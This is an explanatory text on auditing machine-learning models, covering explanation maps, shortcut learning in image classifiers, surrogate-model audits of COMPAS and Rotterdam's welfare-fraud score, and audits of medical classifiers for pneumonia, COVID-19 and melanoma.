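A similarity score can't show whether a person would notice the fault. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, the model's answers and one of three kinds of map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

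Across the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the background model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because those models gave wrong answers. This is worrying for the hospital, because a classifier that follows the tag can give right answers for as long as the tag predicts pneumonia.

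The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings on the same scale:

| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, normal model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
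| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the faulty model. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected it. This is probably the best direct evidence against premise 3, that explanations reveal some of the faults that testing misses.

SmoothGrad and TCAV did make uninformed people more doubtful of the faulty model, though not doubtful enough to stop a sale. Without explanations, they rated both the normal and the faulty model 4. With either method, they rated the normal model 4 and the faulty one 3. The study only asked for a recommendation, but an inspector who responded to that doubt by running more tests might still have found the fault.

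People may also read meaning into explanations that have none. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One had trained on New York listings and the other, which did worse, on listings from Los Angeles. Participants had to choose the more accurate model, much as in the newsgroup study of LIME. Those who saw SHAP explanations chose correctly 61.6% of the time, against 54.8% for a group whose "explanations" were random numbers. SHAP's advantage was therefore about seven percentage points, and a comparison with guessing would have made it look bigger. (Dinu and colleagues suspect that the second group sometimes just picked the model with the lower displayed error.)

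The most favourable of these experiments also used huskies and wolves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,150 people and measured whether explanations helped them predict a model's answers. Three times, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanation. Different people saw different kinds of explanation, and some saw none, which provided the comparison group that the original husky study lacked.

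By the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the husky classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. Maps unrelated to the model didn't help. Several methods also helped people predict how a network classified two families of leaves, though most of these people couldn't have classified the leaves themselves.

But no method helped with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because the maps highlighted similar-looking parts of both animals. Knowing that the network relies on the ears doesn't help much if you can't tell which feature of the ears it uses. Rudin makes the same objection to relevance maps. Reliance on the snow behind the wolves was easy to spot because the maps only had to show its location.

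Together, these results suggest that explanations help when the cue is large, visible and easy to name, and when readers have a reason to work out what the model is doing. Participants in the husky experiment had to predict the model's answers, which made them look for a rule. But the quality testers could glance at a map and approve the product.

### Do maps highlight whatever stands out?

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic problem that a map might highlight a tag simply because the tag stands out in the picture, whether or not the model relies on it.

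They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it said nothing about the animal. The last version had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

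| Training images | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The top row shows that the network used a shortcut. Its score was highest, at 0.92, when the watermark predicted the animal, and fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer did. If maps reveal what a model has learned, this network's maps should put far more relevance on the watermark than the balanced network's.

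Clark and colleagues found that explanations barely distinguished networks trained on confounded images from those trained on balanced images. They divided the average relevance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. With all five attribution methods, the ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, regardless of how the network had trained. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (as measured by R²), while the type of training images explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar pictures.

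They also stored the same images with the numbers reversed, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The networks performed about as well as before. But with LRP's ε-rule, the watermark now reduced the relevance of its area, although the picture looked the same. This makes sense because the basic LRP rule gives no relevance to pixels with a value of zero. LRP's αβ-rule still gave the watermark more relevance, so the choice of rule could reverse the result.

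All this makes it hard to infer much from one watermark highlighted in a map. The claim that the maps depend little on the model is less certain, for two reasons.

A network's output can depend on a watermark that doesn't predict the label. Suppose one pixel contains a useful signal plus the watermark, and another contains only the watermark. A good network could subtract the second from the first to recover the signal. The second pixel contains no information about whether the image shows a cat or a dog, but the output depends on it, so a faithful attribution should give it relevance. Clark and colleagues discuss this possibility, which statisticians call suppression, but reject it as the main explanation because watermarks received the most relevance in networks trained without them. But the bottom row of the table suggests that watermarks affected those networks too, since their scores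 fell from 0.90 to 0.87 and 0.85. Some of the relevance might therefore have been correct. One could test this by removing the watermark from each image and checking whether the brighter maps went with larger changes in output.

Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which removes the distinction between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" fairly consistently in a network that had learned the shortcut, but not in a balanced one, so signed maps might have separated the two better.

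The experiment was partly a response to the discovery of the horse tag, and Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings. The horse finding still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the tag in and out of photographs. Their neural network's maps also highlighted the horse and rider on photographs from the same benchmark, which prominence alone wouldn't explain, although this comparison is weaker than the editing because the two models were of different kinds. But a bright watermark on a map should not be treated as proof on its own, a practice that the garbage-truck watermark had already called into question.

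### Searching without a suspicion

The discovery of the padding around the aeroplanes is harder to explain by prominence, because plain blue bands at the edge of a sky don't stand out. People noticed them only after clustering the maps. This probably worked because clustering compared hundreds of maps from the same model, and a pattern that is faint in each map can still be consistent across them.

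Researchers have since tried to automate more of the search. One early approach, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar ones to suggest concepts for TCAV. It can only suggest a concept that gets its own segment. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation on their planted faults, it separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the images and failed on the stripes and the blur.

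Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the model's mistakes instead. They assume that the inspector can read the activations and has a set of images with correct labels, but has no list of possible biases and can't retrain anything. For a network that sorts waterbirds from landbirds, the method works as follows:

1. Cut patches from the images that the network called "waterbird", and decompose their activations into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts. People can see what each one means by looking at the patches that activate it most.
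2. Take each mistake, and shift the activations slightly in the direction that would correct it.
3. Record which concepts this shift switches on or off.
4. Rank the concepts. The most suspicious ones switch on when the shift corrects a missed waterbird, and switch off when it corrects a landbird that the network had called a waterbird.

The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still has a waterbird's body, so the missing feature is more likely to be the usual water behind it. A concept's score is the average of two rates, how consistently it switches on for the misses and how consistently it switches off for the false positives. If those rates are 0.7 and 0.6, for instance, the score is 0.65.

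On a benchmark where most waterbirds appear in front of water, concepts that scored above 0.55 consisted mainly of background. The results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where blond hair is correlated with gender. The top concepts had an average correlation of only 0.16 with gender, against 0.12 for the others. Vitry and colleagues suggest that a list of small patches can't easily represent something as general as gender. They also chose the 0.55 threshold on data where they knew the answer, so it may not suit other models.

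This approach would suit the invented X-ray vendor, because the 200 test images that break the tag rule provide the mistakes the approach needs. If the tag and the disease always appeared together, there would be no such mistakes to use. The hospital couldn't use the approach with only query access.

*ConceptScope* (2025) searches the dataset instead of the model. It uses concepts from a general-purpose image network to find biases in collections such as ImageNet, including some that researchers had not recognised before. Like access to the training images, this method can show that a shortcut was available but not that a classifier uses it. The concepts are also less reliable on specialised images, which may include X-rays.

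### From a suggestion to a test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a mathematical reason not to rely on an attribution map alone. It proves that with complete and linear methods, such as SHAP, a positive attribution doesn't generally imply that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

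A feature can have an attribution of zero even when changing it would change the output. Suppose a model's only feature is brightness, the baseline is 0 and the image has brightness 1. The model's output is 0.3 at both values but 0.9 at a brightness of 0.5. Since there is only one feature, its attribution has to be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, yet dimming the image by half would triple the output. To find out how the output responds to brightness, an inspector has to vary the brightness and rerun the model.

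The evidence therefore supports using maps to suggest faults and other tests to confirm them. For the hospital's radiologists, this could work as follows.

An explanation method can be tested on a known fault. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", which means training a model that must use a certain feature and checking that the explanation highlights it. The hospital could ask an outside expert to do this with a small public network and a tag like the hospital's. If LIME misses that tag, its failure to find a fault in the vendor's product is very weak evidence that the product has none.

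The radiologists should collect suggestions from many explanations, since a false alarm at this stage takes only the time needed to test it. They should include tagged and untagged images from every scanner, because a map can only highlight a tag that is in the image. They also need maps for the answer that the tag supports, so if the tag counts as evidence for pneumonia, they need maps for "pneumonia". Anyone with access to the weights should cluster the maps as well as read them one by one.

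The hospital can test whether the tag changes the classifier's answers by calculating the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, which needs only query access. Suppose the radiologists take 400 untagged X-rays that the classifier calls "no pneumonia" and paste a tag into the corner of each. If 352 of the answers change to "pneumonia", the score is 0.88, above the cut-off for a faulty model. They should also paste a blank rectangle of the same size into the same corner. If that changes only 8 answers, the tag itself is responsible rather than the editing. They could also erase real tags and check whether "pneumonia" answers change to "no pneumonia".

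If a rival product's maps are just as bright over the tag, but pasting the tag doesn't change its answers, then a bright tag is weak evidence about either product. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) used pairs of models in a similar way and found that some attribution methods are more prone to false positives than others.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, quantify this comparison. Alongside the audited model, they use a reference model trained on balanced data, where the suspected attribute no longer predicts the label, and an attribute model trained to predict the attribute itself. They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by relevance for each model. They then check whether the audited model's ranking still agrees with the attribute model's after removing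 whatever the reference model's ranking can explain. If it does, the audited model is probably relying on squares that matter for the attribute and not for the task.

Researchers group images with similar patterns, because an average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. They also mask regions to see how the predictions change. The method needs labels for the attribute, so it can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. It also requires training two more models, which is realistic for a regulator or a research group but probably not for a hospital.

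A rival product is a cheaper comparison model, but it may have been trained on X-rays from the same hospitals and learned the same shortcut. Both products' maps would then be bright because both models rely on that shortcut. If the maps look alike, the radiologists should rely on what happened when they pasted in the tag.

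## Auditing secret risk scores with surrogate models

The radiologists have query access, so they can paste a tag into an X-ray and resubmit it. People who study a secret risk score often can't send the software an invented defendant to see its score. A county may release past scores and some facts about each defendant, which leaves outsiders with a table that has one row per person and contains some of the inputs, the score and what the person did afterwards. This table is a small part of outside-the-box access. One way to learn from it is to fit a surrogate for the whole model, whereas LIME fits one around a single input.

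### Comparing the scores with the outcomes

A surrogate for the scores alone shows how they vary with the inputs, but not whether they should. If a loan score rates renters as riskier than homeowners, renters may really default more often. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, therefore fit two models, one to the scores and one to the real outcomes, and look at where they differ:

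1. Collect the audit data. For each person, this means the available features x, the secret score S(x) and the outcome, which is 1 if the person defaulted (for example) and 0 otherwise.
2. Check the score's scale by plotting it against the log-odds of the outcome, the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the plot isn't roughly a straight line, transform the score until it is. A Chicago Police score needed this, because it was almost flat below 350 and then rose sharply.
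3. Fit a mimic model, Ŝ, to the scores by minimising the average squared error over all T people, (1/T) Σ (S(x) − Ŝ(x))².
4. Fit an outcome model of the same type to the same people and features, but train it to predict the outcomes.
5. Subtract one model from the other, feature by feature, and calculate a confidence interval for each difference.

The last step restricts the type of model, since there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another. Tan and colleagues use an additive model:

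g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each curve hᵢ shows how much feature i adds to the prediction at each of its values, hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and g sets the scale. Suppose the curve for prior arrests is 0.5 at two arrests in the mimic model and 0.2 in the outcome model. The score then adds 0.3 more risk for two arrests than the outcomes justify.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for judging whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. On 126,457 stops, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was the Chicago score, which predicts involvement in a shooting. The Chicago police had released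 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

So a surrogate can identify a model's inputs under good conditions. But in both cases the table contained every feature the score used, and an auditor of a secret score can't count on that.

### A test for missing features

If a score uses a feature the auditor doesn't have, the mimic model will make larger errors on the people for whom that feature matters. If the feature also helps predict the outcome, the outcome model will tend to make larger errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore check whether the two models' errors are correlated.

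They found almost no correlation for the New York and Chicago scores, or for the online lender Lending Club's loan ratings. For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that the data lack at least one important feature. The COMPAS mimic model also fitted badly, typically missing by about two points on a scale of 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 people to its training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so too little training data probably wasn't the main problem.

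The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, because the outcome model then makes no matching errors. This is a serious gap for an auditor, since a score that penalised defendants for something irrelevant to reoffending could pass.

With that caveat, the comparison suggested several faults in COMPAS. Its scores varied with prior offences much as the outcomes did, but relative to the outcomes they were too low for 18- and 19-year-olds and for men, and too high for women. They were also too high for Black defendants and too low for white ones, though Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

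The finding about women is probably the most useful for an inspector, because it can be checked without a surrogate. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical report behind its investigation, found that among people COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. A high score therefore overstated women's risk compared with men's. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, offers a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

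Tan and colleagues say that an auditor using their method doesn't need to choose a suspect feature in advance. This is an advantage over testing for race alone, but it applies only to features in the table.

### What ProPublica fitted

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain scores for all 18,610 people Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

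Part of the analysis needed no surrogate because it compared scores directly with outcomes, which doesn't depend on how COMPAS computes the scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

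ProPublica also tested whether other differences between the groups explained the gap. It fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether each had received more than a low score. The inputs were race, sex, number of priors, seriousness of the charge, whether the person later reoffended, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after allowing for the other factors. For the separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%.

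The 45% figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no priors and doesn't reoffend. The regression's coefficients give him a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. If he has five priors, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, a relative increase of only 26%.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says its reporters were looking for a relationship between race and high scores that the other factors couldn't account for. A regression can find such a relationship, but the two sides dispute what it implies about how the model works internally.

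### Two surrogates for one score

Rudin's objection to surrogates applies here, because a regression could use race to imitate a score based only on age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An invented score shows how. It is "high" for anyone who is under 25 or has at least three prior arrests, and "low" for everyone else. It has no information about race. There are 200 defendants in two racial groups:

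| Defendants | Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, fewer than three priors | High | 50 | 10 |
| 25 or over, three or more priors | High | 30 | 10 |
| 25 or over, fewer than three priors | Low | 20 | 80 |

One surrogate predicts "high" for group A and "low" for group B. It matches the score for 80 people in each group, or 160 of the 200. Another predicts "high" for anyone under 25 and matches the score for the 60 people in the top row and the 100 in the bottom row, also 160. Both surrogates match the score for 80% of people, but only one uses a feature that the score uses.

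ProPublica's regression included age and priors as well as race, so it is less likely to give a misleading result. But suppose an auditor of the invented score has no data on priors. Among people aged 25 or over, 30 of the 50 in group A have a high score (60%), compared with 10 of the 90 in group B (11%). Race now seems to matter even after controlling for age. If the auditor gets the data on priors and controls for them too, the gap disappears, because everyone in the same row of the table has the same score.

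In either case, 80% of group A and 20% of group B get a high score, and a journalist could reasonably report that disparity. But an auditor can't infer from a surrogate alone that the score uses race. The auditor would also need to know that the surrogate includes every relevant input in the right form, or else test the model directly.

### Reconstructing COMPAS from its lowest scores

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation, but she also had to study COMPAS from the outside. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that both ProPublica and Tan and colleagues fitted models using too few of COMPAS's inputs. If age is correlated with a missing questionnaire answer, for example, the surrogate's estimate of the effect of age will include some of that answer's effect.

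They tried to avoid this by isolating the effect of age:

1. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which only two inputs lower the score, the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. Everything else can only raise it.
2. Someone with no criminal history before the current arrest, and no other risk factors, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age.
3. On a plot of everyone's score against age, the lower edge of the points should then show the effect of age by itself.
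4. Fit a curve to that edge, subtract it from everyone's score, and see which features help to predict what remains.

The edge bent, although it should be a straight line under the guide's formula. Each extra year of age lowered the unrounded general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.033 from there to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

This approach is clever because the missing inputs shouldn't matter for people who have none of the risk factors. But it assumes that such people exist at most ages and that the inputs' effects add up. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, so they could only partly check the first assumption. They say only COMPAS's designers could verify the result.

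If the curve is right, ProPublica's age bands were too broad. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint of the same title. ProPublica's regression treats those two ages identically, but the scores for them on the reconstructed curve differ by 0.34. Some of the apparent effect of race may therefore be due to age.

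Rudin and colleagues then tried to predict the remaining part of the score from the available features, with and without race. A linear model's typical error was 0.573 without race and 0.562 with it. Three more flexible methods gave similarly small differences. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

That claim is somewhat stronger than the results support. Including race slightly improved predictions of both the general and the violent score with all four methods. A small improvement in accuracy is also compatible with a fairly large gap in scores between racial groups. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.22 points for reasons unrelated to the other features, leaving race out would raise the linear model's error by about the amount observed. On the reconstructed curve, 0.22 points is the effect of being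 four years younger. Such a gap could come from questionnaire items that are correlated with race, such as one about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. Neither ProPublica's data nor this reconstruction can show whether it does.

The preprint gives a simpler example of how a racial disparity can arise without using race. A rule based only on age, which predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else, wrongly flags Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was about 21 points, so age might account for part of it.

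The reconstruction also drew attention to people with surprisingly low scores. One person had 22 prior arrests and the lowest possible score for violence. Rudin and colleagues argue that the guide's formula should not produce this score unless somebody entered the data wrongly or left some out. They can't confirm such an error, but a county official with access to the original questionnaire could.

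### Northpointe's response

Northpointe, later renamed equivant, has for years disputed outsiders' descriptions of its inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* objected to a 2018 article that said COMPAS used 137 inputs. The company said that the risk assessment has only six, and that most of the 137 are for assessing a defendant's needs.

Two of the company's representatives also replied to the reconstruction. They called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and said that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and answer that the formula is an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily read it as one. They also take the reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had guessed.

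They accept some corrections. The violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 variables, which weakens Rudin's argument about typing errors. At the same 1% error rate, about 23% of violence scores would have a wrong input, rather than 73%.

Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the lower edge of the plot for criminal history became somewhat clearer. They may therefore have originally found that COMPAS depended only weakly on criminal history partly because they counted charges instead of arrests. This correction from the vendor changed the results more than fitting another flexible model would have.

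The company says every agency that uses COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. If so, Broward County itself could have answered the question about race. But Rudin and colleagues point out that defendants were told only that the calculation was proprietary.

### Changing the inputs

An auditor who can query a risk-scoring model doesn't need a surrogate to infer which features it uses. Tan and colleagues cite several methods that remove, shuffle or obscure a feature and measure how the predictions change.

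Datta, Sen and Zick introduced quantitative input influence in 2016. In its basic form, the auditor replaces one input with random values from the population, keeps the others fixed, and records how often the result changes. For the invented score, replacing race changes nothing, so its influence is zero. To measure the influence of age, the auditor gives everyone a random age. Since 60 of the 200 defendants (30%) are under 25, about 42 of those 60 would be given an age of 25 or over, and their scores would change. About 30 of the 100 older people with few priors would be given an age under 25, and their scores would change too. The 40 people with many priors would keep their high scores. About 72 of the 200 scores would therefore change, so the influence of age is 36%.

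Also in 2016, Adler and colleagues proposed a way to measure *indirect* influence. The auditor alters the other features until they no longer reveal the feature of interest, then measures how much the model's accuracy falls. For the invented score, this means altering age and priors until they no longer reveal a person's race. Many people's scores would then change, even though race is not an input.

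The measure an auditor needs depends on the standard. If a rule forbids using race as an input, the auditor needs the direct measure. If it forbids large differences between groups, the auditor can compare their scores and use indirect influence to investigate the cause. Removing race from the inputs doesn't solve that problem, as Tan and colleagues explain, because a model can learn the same pattern from correlated features, such as income or education. They therefore include race in their mimic models even when the original score leaves it out.

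Changing one input at a time can also produce profiles of people who couldn't exist, such as an 18-year-old with 20 years of employment. The model's score for such a profile may be a poor guide to how it scores real people.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) got much better access to a public-sector score than ProPublica did. For two years, it sought the training data, model file and code for systems that governments use to assess people who receive public services, making more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. It eventually focused on Rotterdam, which had used an algorithm since 2018 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud.

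The journalists obtained all three, according to *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a description of the system. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that city officials sent them key information by accident.

The consultancy Accenture had built the model and promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a white paper, according to the Pulitzer Center. The model combines many decision trees, so it is hard to follow even with the file, but the journalists could run it. They tested it on anonymised data about the city's inhabitants (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). According to a version of the story from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they reconstructed the system, examined its inputs, data processing and scores, and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. One of the factors was language skills, which can be a proxy for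 ethnicity.

The main method was therefore to test the model itself rather than a surrogate, which avoids the problem that divided ProPublica and Rudin. Anyone with the model file can run an intervention test, for instance by changing only a person's recorded language skills.

Rotterdam could have tested its model for bias before any journalist asked for the model, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias either.

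## Audits of medical image classifiers

Unlike the journalists in Rotterdam, who had the city's actual model, researchers who audit medical classifiers often can't get the product they want to study. Instead, they train a copy on public images, extract the weights from a phone app, or test the product the way any customer could. Researchers found some of the best-known faults in medical AI through these audits, although explanations helped less than later accounts suggest.

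### The pneumonia classifier and the metal token

The pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify the hospital comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers had full access because they trained the networks themselves, following a published design. They used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a third collection, from Indiana, as an outside test. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

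The first sign of trouble was a set of test scores. These are the AUROC scores for the network that trained on both hospitals, based on pairs of X-rays with and without pneumonia:

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

A network can do better on X-rays from two hospitals together than on those from either one, because many of the comparisons are then between an X-ray from Mount Sinai and one from the NIH, and the network can get most of those right by recognising the hospital. Of the X-rays with pneumonia, 91% came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from the NIH. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without, a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image puts about 73% of the pairs in the right order and 2% in the wrong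 order. The other 25% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

They then tested the idea by building training sets that differed only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, and the test did not use an explanation method.

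Zech and colleagues used heatmaps afterwards, on a different network that they had trained to recognise the hospital. It did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network did not need the token. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The popular account, that a heatmap revealed the pneumonia classifier's use of the token, confuses the two networks. Even *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis on this kind of audit, partly credits heatmaps with the discovery.

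Another network could tell without error whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images. The emergency department's scanner came from a different manufacturer, and the hospital's archive stored that scanner's images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text, including a label for portable scanners. This seems to be the case behind Rudin's remark that even an explainable model would have exposed the word "portable". If so, it doesn't support the remark very well, because people found the text by looking at the X-rays.

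The network trained on both hospitals may not have been bad. At each hospital, it did about as well as a network trained there alone. In Indiana, it did slightly better than either single-hospital network, though that comparison is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. It had probably learned to recognise both the hospital and disease in the lungs. The 0.931 is misleading, and it is the figure a vendor would advertise.

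### COVID-19 classifiers and their shortcuts

During the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited this work by rebuilding it. Many of the teams had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. The auditors built one dataset the same way, with 408 COVID-19 images, most cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 images from the NIH. They built a second from images from the Valencia region of Spain, in which the two sources were more alike.

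DeGrave reports that networks trained on the first collection had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that collection and 0.76 on the Spanish images. For networks trained on the Spanish images, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on Spanish images to 0.70 on the first collection. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the networks trained on the first collection lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

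DeGrave and colleagues made relevance maps to find out what the networks had learned. They used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares the image with many real images instead of one blank one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

The auditors then trained two networks to repaint COVID-negative X-rays to look COVID-positive, and the reverse. The repainted lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but the markers often changed too. The repainted X-rays show how the two groups of images differ, but a classifier might ignore some of those differences. The auditors therefore ran their classifiers on the repainted X-rays, and the classifiers reliably reversed their answers.

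The most convincing evidence comes from a test in which the auditors swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the X-ray without the disease, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the X-ray with COVID-19, it fell only from almost 100% to about 99%. For comparison, the auditors also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None lowered the estimate for the COVID-19 image as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised it as much for the other image. A test on a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the networks used the markers more generally.

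Some of the original teams had also made heatmaps. Each team published one to three, and none reported any shortcuts. DeGrave concludes that auditors should look at maps for a whole population of images, which is probably right, though it takes a lot of work.

Although the Spanish images had already exposed the problem that the maps helped to name, DeGrave and colleagues argue that an outside test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. For example, more men than women had COVID-19 in both collections, and networks can learn to tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. A network that used sex would keep some of its score on the new images, and this would be mistaken for skill. From this they conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That goes further than the evidence, because they showed that a network can recognise a patient's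 sex but not that the COVID-19 networks relied on it.

Knowing about the markers didn't lead to an easy fix. When the auditors cropped each X-ray to its central 75% and retrained the networks, they did no better on outside images, presumably because they used other shortcuts. The networks improved when the positive and negative training images came from the same hospitals and the same period. Their score on the first collection rose from 0.70 to 0.80, although the new training set was about a twentieth of the size.

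### Testing a product without seeing inside it

Moleanalyzer-Pro is a commercial classifier that dermatologists in Europe use to help recognise melanoma. Doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University, tested whether the ink affects the classifier by comparing its outputs for the same moles with and without ink. Of 107 benign moles, the classifier classified 16% as melanomas without ink and 54% with it.

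The effect is very large, and anyone with query access could have measured it. The customer can also act on it without the vendor's help, and Winkler and colleagues advised doctors not to mark the skin before taking the photograph. But somebody had to think of the ink first. Somebody also had to think of scale bars for the later study by Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, in which they pasted various manufacturers' scale bars onto pictures of 130 moles and melanomas.

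A more recent test of the same product measured how much its answers vary when nothing has been added. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 pictures of 385 skin lesions, varying the zoom and rotation and sometimes just taking the picture again. On the first picture of each lesion, the classifier detected 91.9% of the cancers and cleared 87.8% of the benign lesions. Its answer changed between "benign" and "malignant" in 7.5% of the later pictures.

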